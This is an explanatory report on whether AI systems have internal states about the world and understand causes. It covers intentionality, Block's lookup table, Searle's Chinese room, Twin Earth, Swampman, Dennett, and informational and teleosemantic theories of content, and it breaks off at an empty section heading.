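# Whether AI systems have states about the world and understand causes, or only track statistical association

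## What would it mean for an AI system to represent the world or understand causes?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems have internal states that are about things in the world, and about whether these systems understand what causes what. The first disagreement concerns intentionality, the property that a belief, a map or a word has when it is about something. The second concerns causation, the difference between two things occurring together and one bringing about the other. Both disagreements have sharpened since 2020, when GPT-3 became the first widely recognised large language model, a neural network that learns by predicting text. Such a model can write that a falling barometer means a storm is on the way. This leaves open whether anything inside the model is about storms and, separately, whether the model understands that pushing the barometer's needle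 down by hand will not cause one.

### Intentionality, content and reference

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word is misleading because intentionality has no special connection with intending to do something. Intentions are about future actions, but beliefs, hopes and fears are about things too. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, introduces the notion through examples. A belief about the weather in a city is about that city, the lines on a street map are about streets, and the position of the needle on a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. Something can have intentionality even if what it purports to stand for doesn't exist. The name "Zeus" differs from a random scribble because it purports to stand for someone, even though Zeus doesn't exist.

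A state's content is what it represents, and this determines when the state is correct. The belief that it is raining in Paris is correct if it is raining in Paris and mistaken otherwise. Content differs from reference, which is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it picks out. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, so they have the same reference, but someone who thinks they are two planets can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Speaks reports that most theorists conclude that content is distinct from reference and determines it. On this view, "Zeus" can have a content even though it refers to nobody.

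Whether the words a language model produces refer to the world is a separate question from whether its internal activity represents the world. The word "Paris" in the output might refer to the city because of how people have used the word, regardless of what happens inside the network. Internal activity might also be only about language. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a network must track that the subject is plural, and the state that tracks this is about a feature of the sentence. A state about the world would be about something like the keys themselves.

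### Being wrong

A thermometer shows why a state needs more than a reliable connection to something in order to be about it. The height of the mercury varies with the temperature by physical law, so it carries information about the temperature, just as smoke carries information about fire. But information of this kind is never false. A thermometer hung over a stove will read 40 degrees in a room at 20. The mercury still matches the temperature of the air around it, and the reading is wrong only because somebody hung the thermometer there to measure the room.

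Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard example from biology. Flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally bees do too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. That seems wrong, because we want to say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly. A theory of content has to distinguish misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong about what it represents, from a state merely having an unusual cause. The usual solution is to say that the state is about flies because evolution or learning selected it for the function of detecting flies. Whether function can determine what a state is about is one of the main disputes among theories of content. Tyler Burge objects that failing to serve a biological function is a practical failure, which is different from being inaccurate.

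A false answer from a language model doesn't establish that a state in its network misrepresented the facts. The answer is false given what its words ordinarily mean in English, but the network may have no state whose function is to represent those facts accurately.

### Original and derived intentionality

The modern discussion of intentionality, or aboutness, goes back to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that all mental phenomena are directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. Maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples to the second claim. The best defence, according to Speaks, is that their intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on how people interpret or use them. The printed word "rain" is about rain because people use it that way, and if everyone stopped, it would only be ink on a page. Original intentionality does not depend on anyone else's interpretation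 or use, and a person's belief that it is raining seems to have it. On this defence, Brentano's claim is that only minds have original intentionality.

Much of the argument about AI concerns the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Few people would deny that a chatbot's sentence about Paris can inform a reader about Paris, as a gauge informs a driver about fuel, but sceptics deny that the system's states are about anything in their own right. Daniel Dennett, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains, rejected any sharp line between the two kinds, arguing that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. If he is right, the fact that engineers built and trained a network does not by itself put its states in the same class as written words.

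### How language models learn

Since so many arguments appeal to how these systems come about, it helps to know the procedure. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given those before it:

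P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

A good model assigns a high probability to "be" after "To be or not to". During pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over text and code that often totals trillions of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer updates the numbers representing each token based on the tokens around it. This lets a network link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". A pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

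Post-training changes that. Developers first train the model further on example requests paired with good responses. They then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers, commonly by training a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and rewarding the first for scoring well. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming, developers can do without human rankings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model produces several answers to the same problem and a checking program gives each a reward of +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.

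The name "language model" is also a little out of date. Current systems commonly process images as well as text, and many run inside a program (a harness) that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds the results back as new input. Claude Fable 5.1 is one example. Its developer, Anthropic, states in the model's 2026 system card (a public report on its training and testing) that pretraining drew on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The card includes tests on images and on operating a computer, although the model outputs only text. An argument that assumes these systems have only seen text therefore applies only to some models.

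The training objective is not enough to establish what a trained model does. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, for example, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. This inference leaves out post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a model for a full description of the model. Rejecting the inference does not show that a model has any richer capacity, and finding out requires examining the trained model.

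### Understanding causes

A common-sense idea about causes is that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle is an excellent predictor of storms. But if someone sets the needle by hand, without regard to the pressure, its position no longer predicts storms.

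An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. A proper intervention on C changes E, if at all, only through C. A careless one can affect E by some other route. For example, if a doctor gives patients a useless drug, they may recover faster because being treated raises their hopes, even though the drug itself does nothing.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, there was a storm last night. It would still have happened if the barometer had been broken, but probably not if the pressure had stayed high.

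These two abilities give a working definition. A system understands causes in a domain to the extent that it can infer, in new cases, what would happen under an intervention and what would have happened had something been different. This definition allows for degrees of understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a more general account that also allows for degrees, in which a system understands a property of its target when its reliable predictions come from an internal model of real regularities rather than from luck or memorisation.

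The clause about new cases is needed because people have written down an enormous amount of causal knowledge. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can repeat the claim, and can even describe what would happen if everyone stopped smoking, without working anything out. Reading comprehension can also look like causal understanding. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) separates causal relations that a text already states or implies from "What if I do...?" questions and from counterfactuals, which each have their own category. Picking out the flood as the cause in "the road closed because of the flood" belongs to the first category, and is little evidence that the reader could work out what effect a new drain would have.

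### Two independent questions

A system could have states about the world without understanding causes, or the reverse. The table gives a case for each combination.

| | Can answer new questions about interventions and counterfactuals | Cannot answer them |
|---|---|---|
| **Has states about the world** | A forecaster who knows that falling pressure brings storms and that moving the needle does not | An animal that represents rain and runs for shelter, with no idea what brings rain |
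| **Has no states about the world** | A program that solves causal equations whose variables mean nothing to it | A program that measures how closely two unlabelled columns of figures rise and fall together |

Suppose an equation-solver is given two equations, Y = 2X and Z = Y + 3, and told that the variable on the left of each depends on the one on the right. If X is 1, then Y is 2 and Z is 5. If a user then sets Y to 10 from outside, the program discards the first equation, leaves X at 1, and computes that Z is 13. It will do the same for any numbers and for equations it has never processed. One user may take X, Y and Z to be rainfall, the height of a river and the cost of a flood, while another uses the same equations for wages and prices. Nothing in the program favours either reading, so if the variables are about anything, it is because of how the user interprets them.

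Some readers will object that such a program understands nothing, because understanding must be about something and a person who knew about rivers had to supply the equations. Under this stricter definition, causal understanding requires content, so the lower left cell is empty. The animal would still show that content does not require causal understanding. This report uses the weaker definition so that causal understanding can be tested without first settling what the system's states are about. A high score on counterfactual questions is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a system has content about the world. Finding a network state that tracks rain would be equally weak evidence that the network understands how weather works.

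### What is in dispute

The case against AI systems having states about the world starts with someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where each word leads only to other words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text is in this position and cannot learn meaning. Opponents reply that a model might inherit the connections that words in its training text already have to the world, or that post-training, by rewarding accurate answers, gives internal states the function of tracking facts. The disagreement is largely about what determines a state's content, so two people could agree on every engineering detail of a model and still disagree about whether any of its states is about rain.

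The dispute over causes looks more like an ordinary empirical one, though researchers have read the evidence in opposite directions. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models struggle with causal reasoning, and takes their failures on counterfactual questions as the clearest sign. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small test using neuron diagrams, which philosophers use as abstract models of causal situations. A language model correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about nine diagrams, and in those 20 answers it kept everything before the intervention fixed, as people normally do. The two findings are compatible, since the tasks differ and a system may handle one kind of counterfactual well and another badly. Neither finding alone shows how a language model reaches its answers. A correct answer could come from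 a causal model of the situation or from a resemblance to something in the training data.

Freeborn argues that one should first establish whether language models understand human language, and only then whether that gives them a wider understanding of the world, because the two claims need different evidence. A model might understand very well how people write about storms but have a poor understanding of storms themselves.

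Most theories of content do not require consciousness. Some philosophers, however, hold that aboutness derives from conscious experience, so that a state is about something only if it is conscious or suitably related to conscious states. Jerry Fodor dismissed the idea of an essential link between aboutness and consciousness as "intellectual suicide", but according to Pitt (2018) it has been gaining adherents. If aboutness does derive from experience, a network without experience has at most the borrowed aboutness of a fuel gauge, regardless of its training or performance.

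## Can two systems give the same outputs and differ in what their states are about?

Suppose one child has memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 × 12 and another has learned how to multiply. If a teacher asks only for those 144 products, both children give the same outputs. Their outputs will differ at 13 × 14, which only the second child can work out.

Two calculators can give the same outputs on all possible inputs but work differently inside. One might multiply by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Two calculators of the same model also have the same internal organisation. Every state of one has a counterpart in the other, and whenever one state leads to a second, the counterpart of the first leads to the counterpart of the second.

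These are three grades of sameness, and each includes the one before. A(x) and B(x) stand for what systems A and B do after input x, which can be a whole conversation. Sameness on the inputs tried means that A(x) = B(x) for every x in some set of tests. Sameness on all possible inputs means that A(x) = B(x) for every possible x, including inputs nobody has tried. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so for them A(x) has to be the whole set of probabilities, not a single reply.

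Two systems can easily give the same outputs on the inputs someone has tried. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Nobody thinks the program understood her, and a longer conversation would have exposed it. It is harder to say whether two systems could differ in what their states are about if no conversation, however long or well designed, would reveal a difference.

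### A machine that looks everything up

Block argued against the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His counterexample is a machine that has this capacity but does almost no internal processing.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every string of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour. They keep only the strings in which one person's contributions are all sensible, and record them on tape. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner answers with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can reply sensibly in this way for the full hour, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence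 of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Take a conversation of only 100 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but discarding those still leaves far more strings than atoms. For an hour's conversation of 100 twenty-word sentences, Block's rough estimate was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, assuming that only one grammatical sentence in 10¹⁵ makes sense.

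Block replied that the size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent system with that capacity is a contradiction. A coherent description of such a system therefore refutes the claim, even if the system is physically impossible.

Size does matter for actual AI systems. A network with a trillion weights cannot hold a table with 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, so if it replies sensibly across a large share of possible conversations, it must be computing its replies in a way that takes less storage. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text found nowhere in the training data. They are therefore not literally lookup tables, though they could still be doing something much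 shallower than a person does.

Block accepts that a system can work differently from a human being and still be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose psychology reflects different engineering choices, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think. He objects that the table's processing is too simple. Its origin is irrelevant to this objection, because he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

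*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that a table written last year contains no sensible opinions about this morning's events. Block answers that a person can be intelligent and badly out of date. He also argues that programmers could in principle extend the table to control a robot, with an entry for every possible sequence of sensory signals. If some flaw in its behaviour always distinguished the machine from an intelligent person, Block would not have described two systems with the same outputs, and the original question would still be open.

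The machine's lack of intelligence doesn't by itself show that its states lack content. Even if it has no thoughts, and so none about rain, it might have simpler states with content, as a frog's fly detector does on some theories. The sentences on the tape are about rain and Paris in the way that sentences in a book are, because the programmers meant them that way. To conclude that the machine has no original intentionality, one needs the further premise, which is plausible, that a state which only triggers the retrieval of a stored sentence isn't about whatever the sentence describes.

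### The Chinese room

Someone who accepts the verdict on the lookup table can say that its only fault is running the wrong program. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already argued that running a program, whatever the program, is not enough to give a system states that are about anything.

Searle's immediate target was software by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer as a person would, although this was never stated in the story. Enthusiasts concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

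Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. When he answers in Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program with the same rules. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.

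Searle lets his opponent choose any program at all, and argues that a person could still follow it without understanding anything. He explicitly denies that his point is about the same outputs coming from different workings. He even considers a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In this version, the man turns valves in a system of water pipes whose connections each correspond to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

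In the water-pipe case, Searle keeps the system's internal organisation (which state leads to which) the same and changes what it is made of. He thinks that brains have a causal power to produce intentionality and that pipes lack it. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have this power too, and regards that as an empirical question.

The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that they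 would be nothing alike, because the man knows that the English word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers but knows only which Chinese symbol follows which. Searle also argues that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

Searle's answer depends on the unreliable inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does. Suppose a man who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program in the form of rules about strings of digits. He works through the rules in his head, and the digits he calls out encode moves that beat a grandmaster. He doesn't know he is playing chess, but the process he carries out has states that track where the pieces are. Searle would say that those states are about chess pieces only because onlookers interpret the digits that way. He may be right, but the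 man's ignorance doesn't show that he is. Searle also objects that his opponents assume the system understands because it passes the test, which is a fair objection to anyone who offers no other reason.

We also have a more general reason to distrust our reaction to the room. Block reports William Lycan's argument that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's sensory cortex, watching the other molecules bounce about, you might find it equally absurd that this activity was anyone's experience. Block himself thinks that some systems run by a person shuffling symbols would be intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

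The robot reply gives the computer a body, with a television camera for input and arms and legs that it controls. Searle points out that adding a causal connection with the world to the program already concedes a good deal. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Again, his argument depends on what the man inside knows. If a symbol can be about hamburgers because hamburgers cause it and the robot uses it to deal with hamburgers, it doesn't matter whether the man knows this.

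### Same inside, different surroundings

Five years earlier, Hilary Putnam had argued in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) that what a word refers to can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people on Twin Earth, who speak English, call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam supposes that a typical speaker on Earth, Oscar₁, and his Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar₂, were exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and thoughts. He argues that Oscar₁'s word "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

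His reason is that someone who points at a glass and says "this is called water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as what people around them mostly call "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their underlying nature, which scientists may take a long time to discover. So a speaker from Earth who called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, even though nobody at the time could have corrected him.

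One objection is that XYZ is just another kind of water, as heavy water turned out to be. Cohen (2008) gives the reply that heavy water was discovered in the water we already had, where it makes up about one part in 6,500, whereas XYZ is a different liquid that you can also swim in. Putnam allowed some flexibility, writing in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982) that whether he would treat the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating it.

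Human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars could not be physical duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that he has exactly the same concept of both. Suppose he has a molecule-for-molecule double on Twin Earth, where people use the two words the other way round. The two men have the same internal organisation and make the same sounds in response to the same stimulation, but Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms and his double's refers to beeches.

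This conclusion is about reference, and extending it to content requires the principle, which most theorists accept, that content determines reference. If it does, states that refer to different things can't have the same content, so the doubles' thoughts must differ as well as their words. Davidson reaches the same conclusion in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) with a different argument. If people can usually put their thoughts into words correctly, then whatever outside them helps determine what their words mean must also help determine what they think.

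The alternative is to divide content into two kinds. The doubles share "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside them, but differ in "wide" content, which also depends on their surroundings. A psychologist may need only narrow content to explain why both Oscars reach for a glass when thirsty.

We can construct a similar case for AI. Suppose that everything people wrote before 1750 on the two planets consists of the same strings of letters. Engineers on each planet train a network on this text, in the same order and from the same starting weights, and end up with identical networks. If Putnam is right about human speakers, and if the networks' words refer to anything, then "water" refers to H₂O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's.

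### Same inside, different history

Davidson also devised a thought experiment in which only the past varies and the surroundings stay the same. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson says Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He also says Swampman can't mean "house" by the word "house", because he didn't learn it in a context that would give it that meaning. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts at all.

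In a footnote, Davidson leaves open the possibility that an accidental or artificial creature could think. Swampman lacks a past, but once he has spent enough time dealing with people and things, it would make sense to say that he remembers them or thinks about them.

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) agrees that Swampman has no thoughts and adds that, because he also has no evolutionary history, his brain does not have the function of thinking. On teleosemantic theories, which tie content to function, his states therefore have no content.

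Millikan also considers whether the dispute is merely about words. She recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether one of them had gone around a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree trunk. He had been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it, and once everyone knew this there was nothing left to find out. The dispute over Swampman might be similar. In ordinary people, evolution, learning, brain wiring and dealings with the environment all occur together, so nobody has had to decide which of them thought requires. Millikan answers that thoughts refer to things and that only history can determine what they refer to. In her view, Swampman's present abilities don't even narrow down the possibilities.

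Others treat Swampman as a reason to reject theories that make content depend on the past. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) call the case one of the most influential challenges to teleosemantic theories and consider what it means for AI systems, which did not evolve. They find Nicholas Shea's answer useful. Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content but holds that Swampman would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback.

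A long process of correction shaped a trained network's weights, so the network isn't in Swampman's position. The equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match those weights exactly. On a historical theory, the trained network could have states about the world while its chance duplicate had none. An ordinary copy, by contrast, is made from the original, so the match is no coincidence, and on such a theory the original's training can count as part of the copy's past.

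The chance duplicate would behave exactly like the trained network, and engineers who examined every weight would find no difference. The same is true of the two networks on Earth and Twin Earth. Engineers could discover the differences in what the networks' states are about only by investigating where the training text came from and how the weights came about.

### Is there anything left to differ?

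Daniel Dennett's view leaves little room for such differences. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) starts from how we predict what things will do. We can predict an alarm clock from physics or, more easily, by assuming that it will work as designed. We usually predict people by working out what a rational agent in their position ought to believe and want, and expecting them to act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He claims that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably, and over a large range, is "in the fullest sense of the word" a believer.

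For Dennett, whether the intentional stance works on a given system is an objective matter, so beliefs are not just a convenient fiction. If astrology predicted some people's lives, those people would be astrological systems, but as far as we know there aren't any. But once the intentional stance works on a system, there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. By this standard, Swampman has beliefs as soon as he walks out of the swamp. The system in the Chinese room can also believe that the man left his hamburger, even if the person manipulating the symbols has no belief about it.

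This fits how we attribute beliefs to people, which we do without examining their brains. It also means that surprising discoveries in neuroscience wouldn't undermine those attributions. If we learned that a friend's brain worked on quite unexpected principles, we would hardly conclude that she had never believed anything.

Dennett's view conflicts with Twin Earth less than one might expect. Someone who takes the intentional stance considers a system's place in the world, and so will interpret Oscar₂ as having beliefs about the liquid on his own planet. But on Dennett's view, two systems cannot differ in belief if they are in the same surroundings and would behave identically there.

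Thermostats are an obvious difficulty for Dennett's view. He is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Searle thinks a theory is refuted if it implies that thermostats literally have beliefs. A defender of Dennett can answer that the intentional stance lets us predict very little about a thermostat, and nothing that we couldn't predict just as easily from its design.

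That answer doesn't help with Block's machine, because the intentional stance predicts the machine's behaviour as extensively as it predicts Aunt Bertha's. Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, tried to exclude the table by also requiring the system to produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each additional step multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this requirement abandons the principle that only behaviour counts, since it concerns what happens inside the system. He also found it unclear. Some cleverly condensed table might meet the requirement if a system need only postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, and human beings might fail it if the explosion must be avoided altogether.

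Dennett's later work suggests a better reason to look inside a system. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. One can transmit any such picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture shows black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He argues that beliefs belong to a real pattern of this kind, which we can discern in people's behaviour. He contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern must ultimately be one of structures in the brain.

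Dennett's standard also applies to whatever produces the behaviour. Aunt Bertha and the table show the same pattern in their replies, and a description of her character and opinions captures it far more briefly than a list of everything she might say. But the table doesn't use that pattern. It stores and searches the list entry by entry, like someone sending the picture dot by dot. Aunt Bertha's brain is vastly smaller than the list, so her replies must come from some more compact organisation. By Dennett's standard, that organisation is also a real pattern, and nothing in how the table works corresponds to it.

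Dennett could accept all this and still deny that the two systems differ in belief. He would then be granting that we could know everything a system would do and still have something to learn about it. In *True Believers*, he distinguishes having a good predictive strategy from knowing why it works. The reason it works also matters in practice, because observers see a system's outputs only on the inputs they have tried, and they need some reason to expect the strategy to succeed on the rest.

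### What each argument establishes

| Argument | What stays the same | What varies | What follows if the premises hold | Premise most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup table | Outputs on all possible inputs | Internal organisation | Behaviour alone never guarantees thought | Looking up stored replies can't amount to thinking |
| Searle's Chinese room | The program | What carries it out | Running a program is not enough for intentionality | If the man doesn't understand, neither does the system |
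| Putnam's Twin Earth | Everything inside | Surroundings | What is inside a speaker doesn't settle what their words refer to | Words like "water" refer to a substance's underlying nature |
| Davidson's Swampman | Everything inside, and the present surroundings | History | One of two physical duplicates can have thoughts while the other has none | Thought requires a causal history |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Outputs on all possible inputs, and surroundings | Internal organisation and history | The two systems have the same beliefs | Being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs |

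Twin Earth has the most secure premises, and it shows that two speakers can produce the same words and refer to different things. But both Oscars have thoughts about a liquid, and they differ only over which liquid. Sceptics about AI need a larger difference, between a system whose states are about the world and one whose states are about nothing, and to establish it they have to rely on the more disputable premises of Block, Searle or Davidson. Even Searle's conclusion would not settle the matter by itself. He argues that a program alone is not enough to give states content, but a working AI system also has a physical make-up, a training history and, in some cases, cameras and tools that connect it to its surroundings. Whether any of these could give its states content depends on what makes a state about one thing and not another.

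## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another?

Flies, and sometimes bees, trigger a state in the frog's brain, F. When F becomes active, the frog's tongue shoots out. Suppose engineers find a state in a language model, R, that becomes active when the text concerns rain. F might be about flies, which is the natural reading, or it might be about small dark moving things or a pattern of light on the frog's retina. Similarly, R might be about rain, the natural reading, or about the word "rain" and the words that tend to appear near it.

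A theory of content should explain what makes one of these answers right without relying on anything that is already about something. If R is about rain because users take it to be, we still need to explain why the users' thoughts are about rain. Most philosophers therefore look for a relation that doesn't involve meaning, such as correlation, causation or a history of selection.

### Information

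The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it carries information about. Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of information in 1981. Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, F carries the information that a fly is present if

P(fly | F) = 1 and P(fly) < 1

F carries the information that a fly is present exactly when F guarantees a fly that was not otherwise certain to be there. Suppose F becomes active 100 times, 95 times because of a fly and 5 times because of a bee. P(fly | F) is then 0.95 and P(fly or bee | F) is 1, so F carries the information that a fly or a bee is present, but not that a fly is present. If information determines content, F is about flies-or-bees and the frog is right all 100 times.

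Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Whenever something unexpected triggers a state, we can add it to the list of things the state is about, and the activation no longer counts as a mistake. If R becomes active at "she rained blows on the door", we can say that R is about rain-or-blows.

Relaxing Dretske's definition still doesn't allow a state to be wrong about what it represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser usage, common in machine learning, in which a state represents anything it depends on statistically. A person's heart rate then represents excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to get the object's position wrong, yet it carries as much information about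 that position as anyone else's, since flipping the image back would recover it.

Information also doesn't determine which link in a causal chain a state is about. Landau and Keren point out that a dog causes a brain state by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, and the state carries information about all three. R is at the end of a longer chain, in which rain falls, somebody notices it and writes a sentence, and the tokens of that sentence reach the network.

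Dretske's first solution was that a state gets its content during a learning period, when only the right things trigger it, and that if other things trigger it later, those are errors. Fodor replied that if a bee had turned up while the state was being learned from flies, it would have triggered the state too, so the state was already reliably connected to flies-or-bees rather than flies alone.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Bees trigger F only because flies do and bees look like flies. If flies stopped triggering F, bees would stop too, but if the frog learned to recognise bees, flies would go on triggering F. Fodor proposed that a state is about X if X triggers it and the ability of anything else to trigger it depends on X's ability to do so, but not the other way round.

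But flies, like bees, trigger F because of how they look. If small dark moving things in general stopped triggering F, both flies and bees would stop triggering it. On Fodor's test, F therefore seems to be about small dark moving things, which include bees. Critics also complain that Fodor doesn't explain why bees triggering F depends on flies triggering it, and not the reverse. That dependence would make sense if F already meant "fly", but the theory was supposed to explain why F has that meaning.

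This test suggests that R is about text rather than rain. Rain affects R only through text, so if sentences about rain stopped activating R, rain could no longer affect it. But if rain stopped leading people to write about it, the sentence "it's pouring" would still activate R in the trained network. Someone who thinks R is about rain can reply that rain affects our own thoughts only through light, sound and touch, and we don't conclude that we think only about those. Fodor's answer for human thoughts was that no fixed list of sensory patterns covers all the ways a thing can appear. No fixed list of sentences covers all the ways of describing rain either, so it is unclear whether he could treat R differently.

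### Use and selection

A state can carry information that the system never uses. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but later parts of the brain have to process them before that information can guide behaviour. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state is about something only if it correlates with that thing because of a causal connection (the information condition) and the system uses the state because it carries that information (the use condition).

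Use without information is not enough. If a random flicker in the frog's brain determined whether it jumped left or right, the frog would use the flicker, but the flicker wouldn't be about anything. Requiring both information and use rules out heart rates and green leaves but still doesn't allow for error. The frog uses F in the same way whether a fly or a bee triggers it. The frog may get stung by the bee, but this counts as a mistake only if the frog was supposed to be catching flies.

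Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If information alone determines what the region's activity represents, it represents faces-or-outlets. But if the region's task is to help us identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error.

Teleosemantic theories explain where such tasks come from. In the version Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, ancestral frogs had a state like F that carried information about flies. It guided their tongues, and the frogs that ate well left more offspring. F exists today because it signalled flies to those ancestors, so signalling flies is its function. When a bee triggers F, F fails to perform that function and so misrepresents. Something can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan's example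 is sperm cells, which have the function of fertilising eggs although very few do.

Shea's version, which lets Swampman acquire content by learning from feedback, can also apply to neural networks. If feedback strengthens a behavior because that behavior succeeds, the states that produced the success can acquire functions without evolution.

The main objection is that selection often doesn't settle which function a state has. In ancestral ponds, flies, frog food and small dark moving things were nearly always the same things, so selection for snapping at one was selection for snapping at the others. Millikan argues that F is about frog food because the systems that use F, such as the stomach, need food to succeed. Karen Neander argues that F is about small, dark, moving things because that is what it is built to respond to, so a bee that triggers F isn't a mistake. Supporters of teleosemantics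 therefore disagree about whether the frog makes the mistake that the theory was designed to explain.

### Structure

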